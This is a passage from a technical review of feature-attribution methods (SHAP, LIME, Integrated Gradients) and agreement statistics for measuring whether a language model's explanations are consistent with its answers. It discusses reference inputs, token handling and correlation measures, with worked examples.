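*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to two sources. One is how a method credits words that interact, as in these examples. The other is what the method substitutes for a missing feature. If features depend on each other, this choice can change the attributions even in a model without interactions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list more assumptions that separate the methods, including the reference input and the kind of altered inputs that count as nearby. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct, because the answer depends on which assumptions one accepts.

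### Is agreement between methods evidence of faithfulness?

An attribution is unfaithful if it misrepresents what the model relied on. A popular way to check faithfulness is to see whether other methods give the same result. In 2019 Jain and Wallace compared an LSTM's attention weights with two simple attributions, found weak rank correlations and concluded that attention is not explanation. They expected sound measures of importance to agree, though they did not treat the other attributions as ground truth. Later researchers used higher agreement as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

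*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) states the underlying assumption that a single trained model can have only one true importance ranking for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be wrong.

The either-word model is a counterexample. For a single decision by this one model, zero and a half are both correct answers to precise questions. The assumption holds only once someone has defined "importance", and the methods define it differently.

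Jukić and colleagues trained DistilBERT with a penalty that kept its internal representation of each word close to the word's original embedding. Earlier work had found that this penalty made attention more faithful. In their experiments, it also raised the average Kendall correlation between attribution methods from 0.15 to 0.33 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. So some of the disagreement comes from the model as well as from the methods. A model that blends information from many words early on may offer less basis for crediting individual words.

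The main objection is that methods can agree because they share a flaw. In the LSTM experiments by Jukić and colleagues, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of exactly 1 on all four datasets. Deep-SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT, so this correlation is not evidence that either is faithful. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a more worrying case in current language models. On a curated dataset with distracting text in the input, gradient methods and attention methods both failed to pick out the tokens that mattered, with negative scores. Agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring. The paper proposes a rival method, so there was an incentive to choose tests on which the older ones do badly, but shared failures are possible even if they are rare.

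Neely and colleagues ask which method could serve as the standard for the others, and argue that researchers should stop evaluating attention by its agreement with attributions. They propose instead that people check whether the results fit human intuition for the task. This tests whether an attribution is plausible, but a model can easily reach an answer for reasons no person would have guessed.

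Despite these objections, agreement is still useful as weaker evidence. If two methods that work in different ways both give "metal" the most credit, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of either, though it could come from a flaw they share. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a bad method, a noisy estimate or two methods correctly measuring different things.

Studies can also get different results from attribution methods with the same names. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.45 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, while Jukić and colleagues report 0.19, although both groups used the same software library. Differences in training or in the reference input could explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause.

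### What the method does to the comparison of two outputs

One might hope that these differences cancel out when the same method produces both the answer vector and the explanation vector. They need not.

Take the gallium question again, with invented scores. Suppose either "hand" or "warm" is enough for the model to answer "gallium". The answer's score is 1 if at least one of those words is present, plus 0.1 if "day" is present. One explanation compares the metal's melting point with the warmth of a hand, and the model writes it only if both "hand" and "warm" are present. Another explanation is about the weather and depends only on "day".

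| | hand | warm | day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer, by removal | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Answer, by SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Warm-hand explanation, by removal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm-hand explanation, by SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weather explanation, by either method | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With SHAP, the cosine similarity to the answer is 0.99 for the warm-hand explanation and 0.14 for the weather explanation. With removal, the values are 0 and 1, respectively (own calculations). Removal gives no credit to the two words that can each produce the answer alone. Only "day" gets any credit, and cosine similarity does not reflect how small that credit is. This is the wrong result for a test of self-consistency, so removing single words is risky whenever a prompt repeats its clues.

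The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank shows that the method can reverse conclusions about real models. These are the average scores that Admoni and colleagues report for the three datasets on which they ran both methods with both models:

| Dataset and statistic | LIME, 8B model | LIME, 3B model | Layer Integrated Gradients, 8B model | Layer Integrated Gradients, 3B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
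| ECQA, Spearman | 0.185 | 0.223 | 0.417 | 0.387 |
| ARC-Easy, Spearman | 0.124 | 0.197 | 0.464 | 0.456 |
| ARC-Challenge, Spearman | 0.115 | 0.184 | 0.449 | 0.414 |
| ECQA, cosine | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| ARC-Easy, cosine | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| ARC-Challenge, cosine | 0.161 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.019 |

A paper that used only one attribution method and one agreement statistic could have reported either model as more self-consistent. On all three datasets, Spearman correlation is higher for the smaller model with LIME and for the larger model with Layer Integrated Gradients. Cosine similarity gives the opposite result for both methods. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as 0.464 against 0.456, but the LIME gaps are not.

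The method also changes the overall level of the scores. For the 8B model, switching from LIME to Layer Integrated Gradients more than doubles the Spearman correlation and cuts the cosine to about a fifth of its value or less. The higher Spearman figures do not establish that Layer Integrated Gradients reveals more self-consistency, because the method itself may raise them. Every Integrated Gradients score depends partly on the distance between the token's embedding and the reference input, which is the same for the answer and the explanation. Tokens far from the reference may therefore tend to get large scores in both vectors, whatever the model wrote, and this would raise agreement just as a shared preference for nouns would. This is only a guess about the cause.

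### Do LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients pick the same explanations?

Admoni and colleagues also tested whether LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients rank the same explanations highest. For 10,880 ECQA questions, they used each method to rank the five explanations of each answer by their agreement with that answer. They report a top-1 agreement of about 0.2 and a top-3 agreement of about 0.6, and describe this as moderate agreement.

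These are the values that chance would give. Two unrelated rankings of five explanations have the same one at the top a fifth of the time, which is 0.2. The paper does not define top-3 agreement, but there are two natural readings, and chance gives 0.6 on both:

- **The average share of the top three that the rankings have in common.** Each explanation in one top three has a 3 in 5 chance of being in the other.
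- **How often the top explanation in one ranking is among the top three in the other.** The chance is again 3 in 5.

A stricter reading, that the two top-three sets are identical, fits poorly with the top-1 figure of 0.2. Chance would then give only 0.1, so 0.6 would be impressive. But if the sets matched 60% of the time, the top explanation should match about 27% of the time even if the order within each set were random (own calculations).

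The figures are rounded, and with nearly 11,000 questions, a true top-1 rate of 0.22 would be reliably above chance. But it would have little practical use, since it would give two more matches per hundred questions than chance.

So the result gives no good evidence that the two methods agree at all about which of a model's explanations is the most self-consistent. This also affects training, because Admoni and colleagues train models to prefer the highest-scoring explanation to the lowest-scoring one, and the choice of method largely determines which explanation scores highest. This is consistent with their finding that gains under one method mostly fail to carry over to the other.

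The two methods could agree about which words matter and still rank the five explanations differently. The explanations come from the same model and justify the same answer, so their true self-consistency may hardly differ, and small errors in each method would then be enough to reorder the rankings. Running LIME twice on the same explanations, with fresh random samples, would help to distinguish such errors from real disagreement. If LIME cannot reproduce its own ranking, its failure to match another method's ranking is weak evidence about what the two methods measure.

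### Picking a method, and reporting two

Compute and model access narrow the choice. The table (own calculations) assumes a 200-token prompt and one output to explain. It uses Admoni and colleagues' settings for LIME and Integrated Gradients, and Parcalabescu and Frank's sampling rule for SHAP.

| Method | Runs of the model | Needs gradients? | What a token's number measures |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Sensitivity of the output to a tiny change in the token |
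| Integrated Gradients | 25 forward, 25 backward | Yes | The token's share of the difference from the reference input |
| Removing one token at a time | 201 forward | No | The effect of losing only this token |
| LIME | 500 forward | No | How well the token's presence predicts the output when others are missing too |
| SHAP | 401 forward | No | What the token adds on average, over all subsets of the others |

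*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes removal, which papers usually call occlusion, as working without access to a model's gradients. LIME and SHAP don't need gradients either, so these methods are the natural candidates for commercial models. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) ran methods of this kind on Claude-4.6-Sonnet and ChatGPT-5, which had to decide whether two database records described the same thing. Each altered input requires a call to the model.

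Their task has a yes-or-no answer, so checking whether the answer flips is enough. Computing an explanation vector, however, requires the probability that the model would write the same explanation from an altered prompt. A service that does not return probabilities for user-supplied text cannot provide this directly.

Teofili and colleagues cut computation by up to a factor of ten by asking the model which features mattered and altering only those. This is sensible for their purpose but unsuitable for testing self-consistency. Only words the model named could get any credit for the answer, so the attribution might automatically agree with the model's explanation.

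There is less evidence on the quality of attribution methods than on how much compute they need. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that SHAP and another Shapley method did consistently well at explaining text classifiers, and that gradient methods did worse. However, its tests may favour SHAP, because they masked parts of the input and looked at the predictions, which is close to what SHAP does. *DMDIntel* (2026) also found that SHAP recovered more of the expected words than Integrated Gradients on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, but its detailed comparison covers only a few example sentences, and it too proposes a competing method. Im and colleagues' results are more favourable to Integrated Gradients, although they concern internal edits.

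In principle, SHAP is the best choice for comparing an answer with its explanation, because it neither ignores repeated clues nor counts joint effects twice. Noise may reduce that advantage when the sample is small. Integrated Gradients also gives credit to repeated clues, and it needs much less computation when gradients are available. When gradients are unavailable, LIME is a reasonable choice, provided the report states how many altered inputs LIME used and how it weighted them.

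An attribution method's popularity is a poor reason to choose it. The 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) mentioned SHAP most often (8 mentions), followed by LIME (7) and gradient methods (6). When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting attributions and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the responses participants either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

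No single method is clearly right, so it is worth reporting two from different families. Using Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP would be nearly the same as running one test twice. Methods for tracing an output back to training examples show a similar pattern. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 of them and finds high agreement within each family, but not enough across families to substitute one for another. Integrated Gradients with either SHAP or LIME is a reasonable pair for input tokens.

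Agreement scores from two attribution methods should be reported separately, not averaged. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. The paper argues that averaging such rankings produces a third ranking that does not represent a consensus. Averaging agreement scores has the same problem. If model A beats model B by 0.1 under LIME and loses by 0.1 under Integrated Gradients, the average shows a tie that neither method produced. It is more informative to report that the comparison depends on the method. Researchers should also choose the main method before seeing which one gives the better score.

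## Choosing the reference input and preparing the two vectors

Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all compare the real prompt with versions in which some or all of the tokens are absent. A language model always needs some input, so something has to stand in for the absent tokens. The choice of replacement affects both attribution vectors, as do the processing steps between the raw attributions and the agreement score.

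### What stands in for an absent token

| Stand-in | What the token is compared with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter prompt | Later words move up, and the remaining words may form a different question |
| Padding token | A blank | Models normally ignore padding, and may never have met it in the middle of a sentence |
| Mask token | A gap to fill in | Most models that generate text have no such token |
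| Zero embedding | A list of zeros | No real word has this embedding |
| Other prompts | What usually appears in that position | The result depends on which prompts are used |

The first three suit LIME and SHAP, which switch whole tokens on and off. Integrated Gradients can start from any embeddings, including those of a padding token. Expected Gradients, a variant, starts from many other prompts and averages the results.

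Changing the reference input can reverse the order of two features' contributions, even when the model and the input stay the same. Suppose a model computes $f = 3a + 2b$, and the input is $a = 1$, $b = 2$. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives $a$ a contribution of 3 and $b$ a contribution of 4. With a reference of (0, 1), $b$ rises only from 1 to 2, so the contributions are 3 and 2.

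Both results are correct. If $b$ is about 1 in most prompts, the second reference shows what is unusual about this prompt, while the first also includes the effect of $b$'s usual value.

Now let $f$ be the score of the answer, and let the explanation's score be $g = 4a + b$ (own calculations):

| Reference | Answer vector | Explanation vector | Same top input? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| (0, 0) | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | No | 0.89 |
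| (0, 1) | 3, 2 | 4, 1 | Yes | 0.94 |
| (0, −8) | 3, 20 | 4, 10 | Yes | 0.97 |

The strangest reference gives the highest agreement. Each contribution here is a weight multiplied by the distance from the reference, and that distance is the same for the answer and the explanation, so an input very far from its reference value dominates both vectors. The same effect could explain the high Spearman correlations with Layer Integrated Gradients, as suggested earlier, but the formula doesn't show that it occurred there.

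The same multiplication gives a contribution of exactly zero to any token whose embedding is identical in the prompt and the reference. If the reference is another question in the same template, with the template words in the same positions, those words are excluded without anyone having to list them.

### An experiment with three reference inputs

Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, tried three kinds of reference input on a classifier built from the language model SmolLM3-3B. They explained the classifier's uncertainty about an answer, scored from 0 to 1, rather than the text of an answer or explanation. Their questions described fictional medical conditions and came in pairs, one with a decisive test result and one without.

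The version without the result is an appealing reference because the two prompts differ only in what the result adds, but both need the same number of tokens because Integrated Gradients moves from one to the other position by position. Achara and colleagues lined up the matching text, filled gaps with padding, and sometimes had to omit or repeat tokens. They also kept the original prompt's position numbers and its attention mask, which marks the tokens to ignore.

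These adjustments changed what the attributions explained. The table gives the effect of adding the test result on the classifier's uncertainty, for all four pairs:

| Pair | Reference processed normally | Reference after alignment |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.479 | +0.003 |
| 2 | −0.538 | −0.165 |
| 3 | −0.630 | −0.427 |
| 4 | −0.619 | −0.083 |

In the first pair, the result cut the uncertainty by almost half of the scale, but this effect disappeared after alignment. The usual check on Integrated Gradients would have missed the problem because the attributions still added up almost perfectly to the aligned difference. Running the model on the reference before and after alignment reveals the problem without computing any attributions.

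Four synthetic pairs are too few to show how common such large shifts are. But shifts like these could easily occur when comparing an answer with an explanation, because questions in a dataset rarely have equal lengths.

The usual check compares the sum of the contributions with the difference in the model's output between the real input and the reference. It is still worth running because Integrated Gradients only approximates an integral. In a sampled version of the calculation, the median gap was 0.01 with the aligned prompt, 0.07 with prompts from the training data and 0.64 with a zero embedding, which is large on a scale that ends at 1. Using many more intermediate points brought the gap close to zero for the aligned prompts.

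The order of the tokens was much more stable than their values. Between smaller and larger samples, the median rank correlation was at least 0.98 for all three references, even for the zero embedding. A Spearman correlation between the answer and the explanation could therefore look stable while the underlying values were badly wrong. Admoni and colleagues used 25 steps for Layer Integrated Gradients. Whether 25 is enough depends on the model and the reference, and checking this takes only two more runs of the model per output.

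### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Removing tokens can produce text that no one would write. If LIME gives each of the gallium question's ten words an even chance of being blanked, five are missing on average. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible versions (about 1%, own calculation) have at most one word missing. The model's output on "metal ... hand ... day" may be a poor guide to how it handles the full question.

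Achara and colleagues point out that the output may change because the replacement is unfamiliar, not because the original word was important. This could artificially raise the agreement between the attributions for two outputs. If blanking "melts" leaves a sentence so broken that the model's predictions become less confident overall, both the answer and the explanation become less likely. The word then scores highly in both vectors, even if neither output depends on its meaning.

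Integrated Gradients has a similar problem because it uses intermediate points that may not correspond to any word, such as the point halfway between a zero embedding and the embedding of "metal". A variant, Discretized Integrated Gradients, chooses intermediate points that are closer to real words.

None of the remedies is free:

- Blanking fewer words at a time keeps the prompt readable, but when either of two words is enough for the answer, it gives both too little credit.
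- Replacing a word with another real word keeps the sentence natural, but the new word brings its own meaning. If "planet" replaces "metal", the attribution measures the difference between metals and planets.
- Retraining the model on prompts with gaps, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, makes the gaps familiar, but the result then describes a different model.

A reasonable approach is to use one reference for the main result and repeat the comparison with a second of a different kind, such as padding tokens first and then real prompts. If changing the reference changes which model is more self-consistent, the report should say so. The attributions for the answer and the explanation must use the same reference, because otherwise a difference between the two vectors could come from the reference alone.

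### Merging subwords

Many words consist of several tokens, and an attribution method can credit any of them. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, give the example of "unloading", which is tokenized as "un" and "loading". Some attribution methods highlight the first piece and others the second. Attributions for two outputs could differ in the same way. If the answer vector gives the pieces 6 and 1 and the explanation vector gives them 1 and 6, the token scores disagree even though the word's total is 7 in both.

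Ambsdorf had to merge tokens because his two networks split words differently. When one model produces both outputs, the tokens already match, so merging is optional. Merging is still sensible because the way a word is split depends on the tokenizer and has little to do with why the model produced its output.

Adding the contributions of a word's pieces preserves the total, which matters for SHAP and Integrated Gradients because their contributions are meant to add up to a difference in the output. Averaging them breaks that property but avoids favouring words with many pieces. Taking absolute values before adding can also change the result, since two pieces with contributions of +5 and −5 then give 10 instead of 0.

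Kamp and colleagues compared whole phrases. Their sentences averaged 24 tokens in 15 phrases, and attribution methods differed less when compared by the phrases they selected. This may be partly because larger units are easier to match, so a score for phrases is not comparable with a score for words.

### Leaving tokens out

Prompt templates are the easiest case. Words such as "Choose the most plausible answer" are the same in every prompt, and the model may need them to identify the task for both outputs. Keeping them in the comparison could make every explanation look more self-consistent than it is.

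Function words such as "the" and "in" are harder to handle. Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT on E-SNLI and examined the four tokens that each of six attribution methods scored highest. With Integrated Gradients, about 40% of these tokens were stop words (very common words, mostly function words) and about 10% were punctuation. The top tokens from LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient were closer to the mix of words that people highlighted.

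An E-SNLI example normally consists of two sentences, each with a full stop, so the full stops are very unlikely to help the model choose a label. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the preference for punctuation comes from the attribution method. If Integrated Gradients gives undeserved credit to the same full stops in both vectors, it will inflate the agreement between an answer and its explanation.

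They also suggest that some methods find the right region of a sentence but not the exact token, so some of the credit given to a full stop may belong to the word before it. Leaving out the full stop would lose this credit, but comparing larger pieces of text could keep it.

Leaving out function words can completely change the result, as the metal example shows. The table gives each explanation's agreement with the answer, first with all ten words and then without "your", "in", "on" and "a" (own calculations):

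| Words compared | Statistic | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All ten | Spearman | −0.02 | 0.71 |
| Six, without the function words | Spearman | 0.43 | −0.37 |
| All ten | Cosine | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Six, without the function words | Cosine | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Spearman correlation is much higher for Explanation 2 when all ten words are included, but much higher for Explanation 1 when only six are. The four missing words have only 8 of the answer's 100 points, but they take up four of the ten ranks. Explanation 2 gives them the same ranks as the answer, which raises its correlation. Explanation 1 has them in reverse order, and they account for half of its total squared difference in ranks. Cosine similarity barely changes because small numbers contribute little to it.

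The six-word result seems more sensible here, since the order of "in" and "on" probably shouldn't decide which explanation better matches the reasons for "gallium". In other questions, though, filtering with a standard list of function words can remove something essential. Many such lists include "not", which changes the answer when the question is which metal does *not* melt in the hand. Prepositions matter when a question is about where something is.

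The safest procedure is to leave out template words and punctuation, keep negations, and decide about the remaining function words before seeing any scores. With a rank correlation, the score is worth reporting both with and without those function words. A paper should also print the exact list of removed words, because "we removed stop words" can refer to many different lists.

There are also two ways to leave a word out of the vectors. One is to compute attributions for every word and then delete that word's score. The other is to keep the word in the prompt throughout, so the method never tests its absence. This can change the other words' scores. In the earlier SHAP example, "melts" had a contribution of 0.3. If "metal" is always present, "melts" raises the probability of "gallium" from 0.3 to 0.8, so its contribution is 0.5 (own calculation).

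### Keeping or dropping signs

A negative contribution means a word made the output less likely. Whether to keep the sign depends on what should count as agreement.

Suppose "metal" contributes 0.6 to an answer and "warm" contributes −0.4, while their contributions to the explanation are 0.6 and 0.4. The cosine similarity is 0.38 with signs and 1.00 without them (own calculation). If the explanation presents the warm day as a reason for the answer, the lower score is more appropriate, because "warm" counted against that answer.

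Now suppose the question is multiple-choice and the second word is "mercury", one of the options. It probably lowers the probability of "gallium", so its contribution to the answer is negative. The model's explanation is that it chose gallium because mercury is already liquid. Having "mercury" in the prompt makes that explanation more likely, so the word's contribution to the explanation is positive. The numbers could be the same as before, but here the low score penalises an explanation that may be faithful. Any explanation that says why the model rejected an option can have this problem.

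Keeping the signs is the better default, because dropping them loses information and raises the cosine expected by chance. When the scores with and without signs differ a lot, the words whose signs conflict are worth checking. If most of them come from rejected options, the score without signs is probably more accurate.

Gradient methods require a decision about signs even earlier, because they produce a number for every entry of a token's embedding. Achara and colleagues add these numbers with their signs to check the total, and take the square root of the sum of their squares to rank the tokens. For a token with two entries, +3 and −3, the signed sum is 0 and the square root is 4.2. Only the signed sum can be negative, so a paper that reports "Integrated Gradients" without saying how it combined the entries omits an important detail.

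The CC-SHAP formula given earlier keeps the signs when it averages over the output tokens. If it averaged absolute values, neither vector could have negative entries, so the cosine between them could not be negative. But Parcalabescu and Frank report average scores as low as −0.37, so at least some entries must have kept their signs.

The ACL 2024 proceedings list two versions of Parcalabescu and Frank's paper. Readers who want to reproduce the published scores should check which calculation the code performs rather than rely on a printed formula with absolute values in the average.

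The difference also matters for individual words. If "hand" has a ratio of +0.5 for one token of the explanation and −0.5 for the next, its signed average is 0, but the average of its absolute values is 0.5, which could make it one of the most important words in the question.

### Normalising, and averaging over a long explanation

Dividing a whole vector by its total absolute value makes different outputs easier to compare by eye, but it does not affect cosine similarity or Spearman correlation, because neither depends on the overall scale of the vectors.

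Subtracting the mean doesn't change the ranks, but it can greatly change the cosine. In the metal example, every vector has a mean of 10. After subtracting it, the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.90 for Explanation 1, and from 0.43 to 0.02 for Explanation 2 (own calculations). Most of Explanation 2's original score arose because all the numbers were positive. Software that "standardises" attributions usually subtracts the mean, so users may do this without having chosen to.

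Normalising matters more when an explanation has many tokens. CC-SHAP normalises each token so that all tokens count equally, whereas Admoni and colleagues' log-probability of the whole text gives more weight to tokens whose log-probability changes a lot. Halving a probability lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01, so an unlikely word can influence the vector as much as a likely one.

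Neither approach solves the problem of explanations that give the real reason briefly and then elaborate. The example in the first section gave gallium's low melting point as the reason in 8 words, then spent 15 on the warm day and the heat of a hand. Suppose that every word of the first sentence has the same attributions as the answer, and every word of the second has those of Explanation 2. The cosine then depends on how the words are combined (own calculations):

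| How the explanation is combined | Cosine with the answer |
|---|---:|
| Every word counts equally | 0.73 |
| Every sentence counts equally | 0.85 |
| Only the best-matching sentence counts | 1.00 |

Counting only the best sentence would credit the model for giving the true reason somewhere. It would also reward long explanations, since more sentences mean more chances of a good match by luck.

An overall score that counts every word equally is easy to reproduce and makes a good main result, but the scores for individual sentences should accompany it. A score of 0.73 could come from one sentence that matches perfectly and one that does not, or from two mediocre matches, and these would suggest quite different things about the explanation.

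### The answer tokens that the explanation can see

When the explanation comes after the answer, the model's input for the explanation includes the answer. A sentence in the explanation about gallium's melting point may depend mainly on the word "gallium" in the answer, and only slightly on the question. The answer vector has no entry for that word, because it was not yet in the input when the model generated the answer.

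Both CC-SHAP and Admoni and colleagues' method keep the answer in the prompt and compare only the question's contributions. This is fair in that both vectors cover the same words, but it measures only the question's direct influence on the explanation. If "metal" led to "gallium" and "gallium" led to the explanation, "metal" may get almost no credit in the explanation vector, even though it was ultimately responsible for both outputs.

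Correcting this by passing the credit for "gallium" back to the question, in proportion to the answer vector, guarantees higher agreement because it adds a copy of the answer vector to the explanation vector. If "gallium" has as much weight in Explanation 2 as the whole question does, passing its credit back raises the cosine from 0.43 to 0.85 (own calculation). The same correction would raise the score of any explanation that depended on the answer, including one that the model made up afterwards to justify the answer.

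Leaving the answer out is therefore better, as long as the report also gives the share of the attribution that went to the question. In Nguyen's experiments on short answers, that share was only 25%. If it is 5% for some explanation, the agreement score describes a small part of what shaped the text, and small errors in the attributions could change the score a lot. A small share won't be visible in the score, because cosine similarity and Spearman correlation both ignore the size of the vectors.

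When the reasoning comes before the answer, the answer can depend on the reasoning text instead of the question, so the value to report is the share of the answer's attribution that goes to the question.

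## Choosing the agreement statistic

The next step is to choose a formula that turns the two vectors into a score. Five formulas cover most comparisons of whole vectors. Below, $a_j$ is word $j$'s contribution to the answer, $e_j$ is its contribution to the explanation, and $m$ is the number of words.

### What each formula uses and leaves out

**Cosine similarity** is the formula given earlier for CC-SHAP: the sum of the products $a_j e_j$, divided by the lengths of the two vectors.

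**Pearson correlation** is the same calculation after subtracting each vector's mean, $\bar a$ or $\bar e$, from its entries:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)(e_j-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2}}$$

**Spearman correlation** is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no words tie, and $d_j$ is the difference between word $j$'s two ranks, it simplifies to:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

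Admoni and colleagues print the short formula for Spearman's correlation and give tied words their average rank. The formula is only approximate when there are ties, and an attribution vector can have many words tied at zero, so applying the Pearson formula to the ranks is safer.

**Kendall correlation**, described earlier, compares the $C$ pairs of words that the two vectors put in the same order with the $D$ pairs in opposite orders. Without ties:

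$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

Krishna and colleagues use pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that two attributions rank in the same order. Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice that share minus one.

**Sign agreement** is the share of words whose two contributions have the same sign. Krishna and colleagues apply it only to the highest-scored features. When computed over all words, it includes words with contributions close to zero, whose signs may be accidental.

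*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains how the first three formulas are related. The table lists the changes that leave each score the same.

| Statistic | Changes that do not affect the score |
|---|---|
| Cosine | Multiplying a whole vector by a positive number |
| Pearson | The same, or adding a constant to every entry |
| Spearman, Kendall | Any change to the values that keeps their order |
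| Sign agreement | Any change to the values that keeps their signs |

Suppose three words contribute 3, 2 and 1 to an answer, and −1, −2 and −3 to its explanation, so that each word makes the answer more likely and the explanation less likely. The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all exactly 1, because the contributions fall in equal steps in both vectors. Cosine similarity is −0.71 and sign agreement is 0 (own calculations). A contribution of zero means that a word had no effect, but the three correlations don't depend on where zero lies.

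### Why the metal example gives opposite results

| Statistic | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cosine | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Pearson | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Spearman | −0.02 | 0.71 |
| Kendall | −0.24 | 0.64 |

These are own calculations, like the others on the metal example. Sign agreement is no help here, because none of the contributions is negative.

Explanation 1 scores well on cosine and Pearson because of two words, "metal" and "melts". Their products, 1,600 and 576, make up 96% of the total in the cosine formula. The other eight words have little effect. Explanation 1 already has them in the worst possible order, so any other arrangement of their points would give a cosine between 0.94 and 1.

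The same rearrangements give Spearman correlations from −0.02 to 1. Spearman weights every word equally, so "a", which has no points in the answer vector, has as much influence as "metal", which has 40. Explanation 2 keeps most of the answer's ranking, so its correlation stays high even though most of the points have moved to "hand" and "warm".

Pearson is much lower than cosine for Explanation 2 because most of that cosine comes from all the numbers being positive. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same effect in embeddings, where a shared non-zero mean inflates cosine and standardising the data removes the excess. When the entries average close to zero, subtracting the mean changes little. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) found in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* that cosine and Pearson are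 essentially equivalent for all the common word vectors they examined.

Square roots and logarithms are also options between raw values and ranks. Taking the square root of every contribution shrinks large entries relative to small ones and changes the Pearson correlations to 0.57 for Explanation 1 and 0.36 for Explanation 2. Logarithms compress the values further. In a worked case in *Classification and Powerlaws* (2009), they change a Pearson correlation from −0.155 to +0.800 and a cosine from 0.198 to 0.967. Logarithms need positive numbers, but square roots also work for signed attributions if the root is taken of the absolute value and the original sign is restored.

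The choice of statistic depends largely on how much the small contributions should count, which in turn depends on how precisely they were measured. Explanation 1 and the answer differ by at most 9 points on any word, and typically by about 6 on the eight words that change. If repeating the attribution changed each word's contribution by that much, measurement error alone could explain the difference between them. Explanation 2 differs from the answer by 34 points on "metal", which is too much for the same error to explain.

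### The argument for Pearson

Jukić and colleagues make this argument about comparisons between two attribution methods on the same output. Most words in a text have small, similar scores, so a slight change in value can reorder them. Words at the top can also swap places if their scores are close. Kendall's tau is less sensitive to outliers than Spearman's rho, but these reorderings affect it too.

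Their invented example is the film review "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives the first six words scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and gives "great" 1.00. The other gives the first six words the same scores in reverse order and gives "great" 0.80. The Kendall correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.43, and the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

Pearson seems more accurate here, since both methods assign nearly all of the attribution to "great". But the 0.99 depends entirely on that word, and without it Pearson is −1 (own calculation). When one vector has a dominant entry, Pearson mostly measures whether the other vector's dominant entry is in the same place.

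Jukić and colleagues then compare Pearson and Kendall on real attributions. Pearson is higher for every pair of methods except DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on the LSTM, where both statistics are 1. They take this as a sign that Kendall penalised trivial differences in rank, and they consider the higher scores a better estimate of agreement.

Much of that difference, however, is a change of units. Suppose the two contributions of each word follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. Pick two words at random and subtract one word's contributions from the other's. The two differences also have correlation $r$, and they have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. Kendall is twice this probability minus one, so:

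$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r), \qquad r = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)$$

A Kendall correlation of 0.43 therefore corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.63 between the same two vectors. The table applies this formula to two of the comparisons by Jukić and colleagues. Besides SST-2, the datasets cover subjective and objective sentences (SUBJ), question types (TREC) and whole film reviews (IMDB).

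| Model and methods | Dataset | Kendall | Pearson expected from Kendall | Pearson reported |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM: DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients | SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| | SST-2 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| | TREC | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| | IMDB | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT: Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients | SUBJ | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| | SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| | TREC | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
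| | IMDB | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The change of units accounts for about two thirds of the total gap in these eight rows (own calculations). For the LSTM on SUBJ and SST-2, it accounts for nearly all of the gap. For Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the LSTM, the reported Pearson correlation is slightly below the expected one on three of the four datasets.

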